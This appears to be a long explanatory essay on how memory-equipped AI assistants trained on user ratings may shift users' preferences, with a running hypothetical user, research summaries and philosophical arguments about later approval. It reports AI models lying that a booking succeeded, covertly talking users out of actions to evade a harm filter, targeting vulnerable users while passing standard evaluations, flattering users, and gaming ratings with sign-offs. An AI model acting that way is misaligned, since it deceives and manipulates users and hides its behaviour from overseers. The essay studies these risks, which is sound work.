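Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for two failures. In cross-domain leakage, a note about one part of a person's life affects an answer about another part where it is irrelevant. The median failure rate was 53%. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model sides with a belief or self-image in the notes when the question calls for a neutral answer. The median failure rate was 97%, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59% of the questions.

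The researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a model as failing if it went wrong in any one of three attempts, so these rates don't represent everyday conversations. The models are also no longer the newest. But sycophancy fell substantially when the researchers removed the notes, which shows that the notes make a difference. The failure rate was especially high, at about 95%, when a question invited the model to affirm how the person saw herself. "Values independence" is a note about how Mara sees herself. If she asked whether people like her do better working alone, a model with that note might well say yes, and she would have one more reason to believe it.

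Pension advice is harder for a benchmark to grade. Whether Mara plans to freelance affects what she should do about her pension, so an assistant that mentions it could count as either attentive or intrusive. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions where a model should use the notes, and found that models that did well on these were not reliably better or worse at avoiding the two failures.

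Users have mixed feelings about tailored answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on their personal notes. When the model was told to use the notes where appropriate, people preferred the tailored answer 38.7% of the time and the untailored one 41.9% of the time. When it was encouraged to tailor as much as possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The study used pairs in which the notes made a large difference, so these figures don't describe the average answer, but they suggest that some users would be annoyed by an assistant that kept returning to freelancing. AI judges chose the tailored answers substantially more often than the users did, which could matter if developers train assistants on such judgements.

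### When the person changes and the note doesn't

Suppose Mara's partner loses his job in August. She tells the assistant, but doesn't add that a steady salary now matters more to her, which a friend would probably work out.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can keep track of a user's changing preferences. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Some of a user's preferences changed after a life event, which the user mentioned without stating the new preference. The models then had to choose which of five replies best suited the user now. When the preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually fitted the old preference.

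The best of 25 models got 52.8% right. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models exceeded 25%, but the excess was small. They were also only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty was not specific to change. The questions were also hard because the researchers had kept only those that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations.

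A follow-up with two newer models is stronger evidence that they fail to draw the inference. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations, so the models didn't have to search through months of chat. They scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. People seem to find the inference easier. When three annotators read the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 sampled cases.

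Memory tools didn't solve the problem. A keyword search for relevant messages lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. This is because, if Mara asks about career options, a search for messages about careers will find her many remarks about freelancing but may miss the one about her partner. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory system that stores each change as a separate record, with the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. This improved results on two other benchmarks. The reason field could in principle hold "the assistant recommended it", but the system has no separate field for who prompted a change.

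Preferences also change a lot without an assistant's influence. To make their simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about events they had planned, such as a new experience. For 17.5% of the events that took place or were under way, at least two of the six preferences the person had linked to the event moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that is slow to notice such changes will keep tailoring its answers to the user's old preferences, and may pull her back towards them.

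### A toy model of the loop

A small calculation shows how this pull could work. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are made up.

Let x be the weight that Mara puts on independence, from 0 to 1, and let m be the assistant's estimate of x. In each round of conversation, the assistant tailors its advice to m, and Mara moves a fraction a of the way towards it. The assistant also learns from what she says and moves its estimate a fraction b of the way towards her:

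xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + a(mₜ − xₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + b(xₜ − mₜ)

The gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b each round, so with small fractions like the ones below they end up at the same value. To find it, multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, and add them. The changes cancel, which means that b·x + a·m stays the same throughout. When x and m meet, they must therefore both equal

(b·x₀ + a·m₀) / (a + b)

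Suppose Mara starts at x₀ = 0.3 and the assistant overestimates her at m₀ = 0.7, perhaps because it took a polite reply about freelancing too seriously. Let a = 0.1. The outcome depends on how fast the assistant learns:

| Assistant's learning rate b | Where they meet | Share of the gap that Mara covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 83% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 100% |

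An assistant that updates slowly pulls her further, because its mistaken estimate lasts longer. In the bottom row, it never updates, and she moves all the way to its first guess.

In every row, the assistant's profile of Mara ends up perfectly accurate, so a developer who tested it at the end wouldn't detect that the assistant's mistake had changed what she wanted. The profile can become accurate either because the assistant updates it to match her preferences or because her preferences change to match it.

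The full history of the profile doesn't necessarily help either. In the first row, the estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.58, then to about 0.51, and eventually to 0.40. The estimates would be the same for another user who has always been at 0.40, if the assistant didn't influence her (a = 0) and learned at a rate of b = 0.4. Someone who had only the stored estimates, and didn't know the learning rate, couldn't tell which of the two users the assistant had changed. They would also need to know what each user wanted at the start.

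The model leaves out anything that might pull Mara back, such as her friends, her bank balance or forgetting, but the persuasion experiments found that most of the effect of a conversation faded. Suppose she also moves a fraction c of the way back towards her original 0.3 each round. Then, as long as the assistant keeps learning, both she and the assistant eventually return to 0.3 and the influence disappears. But with a = b = 0.1 and c = 0.05, her weight on independence climbs to about 0.44 by the tenth round and takes roughly another 35 rounds to lose half of that gain, and she may have resigned by then.

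On this model, assistants that keep up better with their users would influence them less by accident. OpenAI's internal tests showed progress of this kind, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. ChatGPT's accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with its 2026 memory system, and the rate at which it followed users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. The second improvement might increase accidental influence, because a model that follows its notes more closely may also push the user harder towards the preferences recorded in them.

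### What users can see and edit

Users can now inspect much of what an assistant has stored about them. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a Memory summary page, where people can view, correct and delete what Gemini remembers. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the page officially supports adults in the US who pay for a Google AI plan, although it also worked in a browser on a free account elsewhere. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people can also open the summary by asking Gemini what it knows about them.

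In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) found that Gemini's summary drew on connected apps as well as chats. When she told Gemini to remove the detail that she had two cats, it could no longer give the number but retained the fact that she had changed something about cats. Deleting a line from the summary may also leave the original conversation in place. In its notice, Google tells people to delete a past chat if they don't want Gemini to use information from it to personalise answers. For Mara, that could mean deleting seven months of chats.

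ChatGPT has a similar page. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a readable summary that users can add to and update. It also describes a separate feature, memory sources, which shows what information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer. A source might be a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email. OpenAI cautions on its help page that the sources may not show every factor that shaped a response.

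Memory sources come closest to showing users where a preference came from. If Mara asked why an answer about pensions mentioned freelancing, she might be able to follow the source back to the conversation in March and see that the assistant had brought up freelancing first. But the feature only points her to the conversation, so she would have to work out for herself who raised the subject. She would also need a reason to look. These pages mainly help people find mistakes, and if Mara opened her summary in October and read "values independence", she would probably think it described her accurately.

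## Are assistants rewarded for shifting the preferences they serve?

In the toy model of memory, the assistant pulled Mara towards its own estimate by accident, and would have done so just as strongly whether or not this improved its ratings. But developers train a model towards whatever behaviour scores well, so if a user gives better scores once her preferences have moved, training may favour the replies that move them.

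### How training on ratings works

Language models first learn to predict text and to imitate good answers. Most developers then train them further with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model prompts, rates its responses, and updates it to make highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct and safe and whether users like it.

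People can't rate millions of responses by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would say. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta does this for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see two replies to the same conversation and pick the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training reduces the loss

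−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where x is the conversation so far, y_c is the reply the annotator chose, y_r is the one she rejected, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Once the reward model predicts the choices reasonably well, the developers train the language model to write replies that it scores highly.

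This procedure treats the reward function as fixed. That simplification is fairly harmless when the ratings come from hired annotators, because the assistant never advises them about their own lives. It is riskier when they come from users who return every day for months. Mara's ratings in September depend on what she wants then, which depends partly on what the assistant told her in April.

### A model where the reward function can change

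Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and one reward function R. They add a set Θ of cognitive states that the person could be in, and give each cognitive state θ its own reward function R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

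T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

so a single action can change both the world and the person who will judge the next action.

The designer must now decide whose judgement counts at each step. One option, among eight that the researchers compare, is to use the person's judgement at the time:

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms)

They call this real-time reward. H is the horizon, the number of steps the score covers. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

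An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person, in the earlier sense of changing the probable course of θ compared with the do-nothing policy π_noop:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop) for every optimal π*.

If at least one of the best policies doesn't influence the person, there is no incentive in this sense, although the system might still happen to influence her. The definition is only about the objective, so it doesn't require the system to have a motive or guarantee that training will find one of the best policies.

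### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the system then does nothing. Bob rates being shown the content at −100 when he is normal and +100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing scores 0 if he starts out normal.

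If the system shows him the content at every step, it loses 100 once and then gains 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

| Horizon H | Doing nothing | Showing the content every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

At H = 2 the two policies tie, so there is no incentive to influence Bob. From H = 3 onwards, the best policy always shows him the content. His original self would score the same ten steps at −1,000, because he doesn't want to see the content even if he comes to like it. But real-time reward uses his original judgement only for the first step.

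The result doesn't depend on these convenient numbers. If influencing the user lowers reward by c in the first step and raises it by g in each later step, it increases total reward once the number of steps, H, exceeds 1 + c/g. With c = 1,000 and g = 10, that takes more than 101 steps, which is not many for an assistant that somebody uses every day.

The same numbers could also fit the pupil who comes to like algebra, if she hates only the first lesson. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable, so the formal structure alone may not be enough to determine whether the system should influence preferences in this way.

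### Why long horizons favour influence

The paper also proves a more general result. Suppose that a person has two possible cognitive states, the original θ and a changed θ′, that every action has a certain outcome, and that she can't change back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that a policy earns in the very long run, starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Suppose also that some policy π satisfies

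r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ) > ε

where s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the person changes, ε is a positive margin, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change her. Then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon H is long enough.

If a system can keep a person more satisfied on average after changing her preferences than it ever could without changing them, it does best by changing them, provided it plans far enough ahead. The gain recurs at every later step, so it eventually outweighs the one-time loss from making the change.

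The margin can be very small, as an invented version of Mara's case shows. Suppose that when the assistant helps with her current job, she gives a thumbs up in 60 of every 100 conversations. If it steers her towards freelancing, she gives a thumbs up in 40 of every 100 at first, while she is unconvinced. After ten conversations this rises to 70, because she enjoys planning to leave more than dealing with her manager. Over 20 conversations, helping gets 12 thumbs up and steering gets 11. They are equal at 30. Over 100, helping gets 60 and steering gets 67, whether or not freelancing is good for her.

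The theorem's assumption that people can't change back is strong. It doesn't hold even for Bob, since the system has to keep showing him the content to keep him converted. If preferences drift back, as attitudes mostly did after the political conversations, the system has to keep renewing its influence, and doing so may no longer be worth it. This matters less for an assistant that talks to Mara several times a week, since it can easily renew its influence.

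### Why short horizons don't solve the problem

A developer might respond by scoring each reply separately and ignoring what happens afterwards. This removes some incentives. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes twenty steps if training only covers five, and training doesn't reward it for accepting a loss now in exchange for a later gain that won't count.

But some influence raises reward immediately. In another of the paper's examples, a system can recommend clickbait, which earns a higher reward at the time but leaves the user disillusioned, so later recommendations earn less. With a horizon of one step, the best choice is always clickbait, but with a longer horizon the later losses count and the best policy avoids it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

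Flattery could work like clickbait in a chat assistant. Mara might give a thumbs up tonight to a reply that calls her business plan brilliant, then trust the assistant less in a month when a friend points out the holes. Counting rewards over a longer horizon would discourage that reply, but it would also give the assistant more incentive to turn her into someone who enjoys planning a business. The researchers conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all such incentives.

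### Earlier versions of the idea

Carroll and colleagues credit the basic argument partly to their co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He wrote in 2019 that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Two papers from 2020 developed specific versions of this argument.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while already acting on it. Its example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whichever goal a parent names. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 points against 1 for medicine. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and it scores best by asking the mother. The researchers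 call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the learner's actions can't change the goal it expects to end up with, averaged over the possible answers.

An assistant could rig what it learns about Mara by choosing its questions. "What do you hate about your job?" and "What would you miss if you left?" will probably get answers that point to different goals. If the assistant can predict both answers and treats whichever one it gets as her real preference, it isn't really finding out what she wants.

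Being unriggable isn't quite enough, as their chess example shows. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a point if its side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the goal, so that it gets the point if its side loses. The probability that the agent will want white to win is one half either way, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent does better by reversing the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, uninfluenceable, under which the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. In the career example, this holds if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one only reveals an answer that was already settled.

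Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether training a system only on immediate results keeps it from influencing people for a later benefit. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would pick it up with enough training. Training only on immediate results is supposed to keep the incentive to influence people hidden.

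They tested this with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next. An agent that learns only from the current round should defect, and with ordinary training the agents almost always did. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from the current round, but agents in large groups now often cooperated, because the selection favoured those that happened to improve their own next round.

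In a toy news recommender, a selection step both made the system accurate sooner and made the simulated users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection increased it. The result is relevant to AI companies, which commonly train several versions of a model and release the one that does best with users. Even if training scores one reply at a time, this choice can favour a model for effects that take days or weeks to appear.

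### Simulated users

A system trained on user ratings could do three things that are easy to confuse. It could game the rating, getting a better score without changing what the user wants, for example by telling Mara that it has submitted a form when it hasn't. It could change her preferences as a side effect that doesn't improve its scores. Or it could change them because the change is rewarded, meaning that training favoured certain replies for their effect on her preferences. A side effect and a rewarded change can look identical in a chat log, so to tell them apart, researchers have to vary the reward and see whether the influence changes with it.

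The most direct evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small language models that already had safety training, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and ratings, trained the model on them, and used the new model for the next round.

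In one setting, users ask the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and they can't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This gamed the rating without changing what users wanted. But the model also learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and learned to discourage the booking instead, which was harder for the filter to catch and probably harder for users to notice.

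Another setting is closer to Mara's case. The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she does, she has a good experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. During training, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. The higher ratings came from the user's changed decision, so training rewarded the model for influencing her.

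Williams and colleagues accept that, realistically, not every user would enjoy the harmful choice, but they argue that a minority might be enough. They base this on a third setting, in which users brought personal problems to a therapy chatbot and only 2% of them gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves, and encouraged them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it was indistinguishable from the original model. A developer who looked at average behaviour would probably miss the problem.

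The researchers also had a model trained in this way write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. So if an assistant learned to steer Mara towards freelancing because this improved its ratings, its written reasoning might just be that independence would be good for her.

This evidence is limited because the users were language models following instructions and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. A simulated user who decides to smoke has changed a choice, which is a weaker effect than acquiring a lasting want. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no clear increase in harmful behaviour, but training was unstable at that length. The result is better evidence about their 2024 training method than about long horizons, so the theorem remains largely untested in language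 models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known sycophancy problem came from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential.

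The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that a user's stored memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

How OpenAI chose the update may have mattered as much as how it trained the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, report that engineers made many versions and tried a handful of them on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation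 going. OpenAI released it anyway and later called the decision wrong. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of selection, and in OpenAI's case daily return was one of the measures.

The episode is good evidence that training on ratings can produce flattery, and that testing whether users come back may not catch it. It doesn't show that ChatGPT changed what people wanted, because nobody reported measuring that. An assistant that urges people to act impulsively may well change some of their preferences, but OpenAI's account gives no reason to think people gave a thumbs up because of those changes rather than because they liked the praise.

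OpenAI said in a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people get tired of, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. But Bob is very satisfied in the long term, so training a model to maximise long-term satisfaction could reward the kind of influence that short-term ratings miss.

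### Training on what real users do

Meta has published more detail than OpenAI about training on user behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because users who give more of them are more likely to keep using the chatbot. The odds that a user was still active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of replies she hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher. This is only a correlation, since people who like a product from the start would both give more hearts and stay longer.

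The researchers then trained three versions of a model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version received 28% more than the 0 version. The 0.3 version was also more positive and bubbly, and it did worse on the researchers' own helpfulness score. When they pushed this training too far, the model began to end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, so this is a fairly pure case of gaming a rating.

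This comes close to the experiment that would settle the question, because Han and colleagues varied the strength of the reward and randomly assigned real users to each version. But they measured only the hearts. They didn't ask people what they wanted from their work or relationships at the start and again a few months later, so they couldn't test whether preferences moved further when hearts counted for more.

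Meta had a more openly commercial goal for the chat characters that Nie and colleagues describe, which was to increase how often and how much people used them. Training kept the earlier conversation fixed and optimised only the next reply, but Meta then compared each new version with the current one for a week on randomly assigned users. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased use, by up to 19.4% on the measure of how much active users engaged.

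These tests can correct mistakes in training. One version scored unusually well with the reward model but lowered the measure used in the tests by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting and set a limit on how high later versions should score with the reward model. But a week-long test can't show why people came back. They might have enjoyed better conversations or more pictures (the new image feature accounted for some of the gains), or they might have come to want more of their social life to be with a chatbot. Each new version is also trained partly on recent conversations, so people who have stopped using the characters no longer contribute much to the next one.

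Some researchers want training to account for longer-term effects. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticises existing methods for counting only people's immediate preferences and ignoring how those preferences may deteriorate over time. It proposes tracking users for longer and using the results as limits on training or as extra reward. Both that choice and the choice of measure matter. If an assistant earns reward when Mara says in six months that she is satisfied, it has an incentive like the one in Bob's case. A test of whether she can still write a good brochure without the assistant would be harder to pass by changing what she wants.

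Methods for training on longer horizons are also improving. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts how users will engage with a model's replies, given their history. When the researchers added negative feedback to a user's history, the predicted engagement changed accordingly. A model trained with the simulator earned more simulated engagement over a long series of interactions than an untrained model or one trained by imitation. The test doesn't show that any real user's preferences shifted, because it took place entirely inside the simulator, which the researchers describe as a useful stand-in for real reactions that can't predict exactly what people will do. But the theorem is about systems like this, which are good at earning engagement from users who change.

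Of the three possibilities, gaming a rating is well established, both in simulations and in models trained on real users' reactions. The experiment with the three dilemmas also provides evidence that assistants can shift people's priorities without being asked to. This looks like a side effect, but the experiment didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't rule out that training had rewarded the shift. Only simulations have shown training rewarding a model for changing what users choose. This may be because nobody has looked for it in real users, although Han and colleagues came close to the right design.

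### The company's own reward

Developers also have a reason to want users to stay. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they get done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people it really helps will want to subscribe long term. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

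There is a reasonable case for counting how often users return, since people come back to useful tools and a company that depends on subscriptions has more to lose from disillusioned users than one paid by the click. A retention target also needn't be used in training. But it can still affect which version a company releases, as it seems to have done with HH, and a subscription that lasts for years gives the company a very long horizon.

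An assistant can also shape a user's preference for returning to it. Suppose Mara renews her subscription because she no longer likes to make career decisions without asking the assistant first. On a chart of how many users return each month, she would look the same as someone who renewed because the assistant had found them a better pension.

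## Can the user's later approval justify the influence?

Suppose Mara sends the letter and a year later has four regular clients. She rereads her old conversations with the assistant, sees how often it brought up freelancing, and types, "I'm glad you kept on at me." If a critic objects that the assistant should not have shaped what she wanted, its developer can point to that message.

Later endorsement is a user's approval, given after the influence, of either the preference she ended up with or the influence itself. A developer can cite approval that users have already given or, while designing an assistant, predict that they will approve. The prediction matters more in practice because the developer has to decide before anyone has approved.

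### The case for yes

The idea that later approval can justify influence comes from writing about parents. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested in *Paternalism* (1972) that a parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will later see the restriction as wise. He called this approval "future-oriented consent". He meant it as a limit on parental power and applied it only to children. For adults, he looked to consent given in advance, as when Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, and to the protections that fully rational people would agree to.

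Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, used actual consent, including later consent, to justify paternalism more generally. Van De Veer's critical reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), quotes the core of Carter's view, which covers people who explicitly consent beforehand or afterwards, and also people who are merely disposed to consent once asked or given relevant information. On this view, Mara wouldn't need to send her message, as long as she would approve if asked.

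Carter was writing about coercion, which is harder to justify than advice. If later approval can excuse someone who physically restrains a person for her own good, it should more easily excuse an assistant that mentioned self-employment too often.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used a similar test in their defence of nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without taking any away: a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the test works well when a nudge helps people do what they already wanted, as when a doctor's text messages remind a forgetful heart patient to take his pills. It also works for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit and does so because of the pictures on the packet. In both cases, the person's judgements before and after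 the nudge agree.

If Mara had wanted to leave for years and kept putting it off, the assistant's suggestions would resemble the doctor's text messages. But she may have had no settled view in February, and Sunstein accepts that his test is hard to apply when a nudge creates or changes a preference.

The test is still attractive because it lets the user judge the influence. Otherwise the developer or the assistant would have to decide what is good for her, which deference was supposed to avoid. After a year of freelancing, Mara also knows things she could only guess at in March, such as how she copes with a month without work.

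### The laundering objection

The assistant may have produced Mara's approval as well as her want. It helped make her someone who values independence, and she now judges its conduct partly by how much independence she has. Laundering means treating later endorsement as making an influence legitimate when the influence itself produced the endorsement. (The political theorist Robert Goodin used "laundering preferences" in the 1980s for something else, the filtering out of bad preferences, such as spiteful ones, before a society counts what its members want.)

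Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, accepts that anyone who decides for a person unable to decide for herself must be able to argue that she will later accept the decision. But he denies that her acceptance is enough. He imagines two people of sound mind with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view against their wishes. Both would come to hold their new beliefs sincerely. He concludes that we are still not permitted to convert them, and says that paternalistic principles do not permit "assaults on one's convictions and character" just because these are likely to secure consent later.

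The example has two converts, and each ends up approving of the belief that the other has just lost. If approval showed that the new belief was better, each belief would be better than the other, which is impossible.

Rawls also requires that paternalism respond to an evident failure of the person's reason or will. Whoever steps in must be guided by justice and by what they know of her more permanent aims or, if they don't know those, by goods anyone would want. Mara was bored in March, but nothing was wrong with her reason. On the other hand, the process in Rawls's example is forced on people, whereas Mara opened the app herself and could argue with it or close it. The example shows that later acceptance isn't enough, but not that seven months of suggestions amount to an assault on anyone's convictions.

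In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) retells the case with a psychiatrist, who says that he may treat a patient because she will be glad he did, and that she will be glad because he will have treated her. Howard also repeats a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns, who blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man may well have meant it, but few people would think his gratitude excused his father.

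One of Howard's explanations is that the father deliberately limited what his son could do with his life. People often come to prefer what is still open to them, so the father couldn't tell whether his son's future gladness would be real support for the decision or a way of coping with it. Mara's approval has a milder version of this problem. Her old job has probably gone to somebody else, and a decision she can't reverse is easier to live with if she thinks it was right. Her opinion in October, before she sent the letter, was at least free of that pressure.

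If developers treat predicted approval as permission to influence people, the AI systems that are best at producing approval will have the most permission. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a man named Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and would then approve of the content that converted him. A test of later approval would therefore pass the policy that the example was meant to warn about.

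### Approval whichever way the advice had gone

Sunstein gives an example in which an employer automatically enrols a woman in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and doesn't want to switch. If her employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. In another example, a patient follows his doctor's advice to have an operation, but would have followed the opposite advice just as readily.

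Sunstein concedes that such people will think they are better off whichever way somebody nudges them. The test can still rule out options they would dislike, but it can't choose among the rest. For that, he suggests studying people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people choose when they have to choose for themselves. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same problem in decisions about life-changing experiences, where people might be happy with either choice.

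Suppose Mara's assistant had favoured asking for a raise and staying. A year later, she might have had more money and a different manager, and told it, "I'm glad you talked me out of quitting." If she would have approved equally of whichever advice she received, her approval is not evidence for either.

A hypothetical trial shows how misleading approval rates can be. A developer randomly gives people who are unhappy at work an assistant that favours freelancing or one that favours staying. A year later, 90% of each group approve of the advice they got. Either figure alone would seem to show that the advice was good. But if at most 10% of people would disapprove of each kind of advice after getting it, at least 80% would have approved of whichever they got.

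More generally, approval is evidence of good advice only if people are more likely to approve of good advice than of bad:

odds that the advice was good, given approval = odds beforehand × P(approval | good advice) / P(approval | bad advice)

Suppose freelancing suits half of the people an assistant steers towards it. If 90% of those it suits approve afterwards and 45% of the others do, then learning that someone approves raises the probability that it suits them from 50% to 67%. If the assistant's influence is strong enough that 90% of the others approve too, learning that someone approves leaves the probability at 50%.

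This assumes that whether freelancing suits Mara doesn't depend on what she later thinks of it. Someone who believes a life goes well as long as the person living it is content would say both assistants gave good advice. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) gives a reason to doubt that view.

Harman starts with an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She knew she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. That seems like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old who is thinking about having a baby can reason in the same way. If she has the baby, she will love the child and be glad it exists, and her gladness will be reasonable and well informed. Harman still thinks she should wait. If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child later and be glad about that.

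Harman argues that someone who would be glad of either choice can still make the wrong one, since the girl's life would go so much better if she waited that having a baby now would be unreasonable. The choice that would make someone more glad isn't always the better one either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. She would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly satisfied at having been prudent if she didn't. Mara might likewise be more enthusiastic about her independence than she would ever have been about a pension, but this doesn't show that leaving was the better choice.

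Harman argues that even if I will reasonably prefer something later, when I am no worse informed and no worse at judging, it doesn't follow that I should prefer it now. People form attachments in the meantime, and these make it reasonable to prefer things that it wasn't reasonable to prefer before. She thinks a similar inference may hold for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth.

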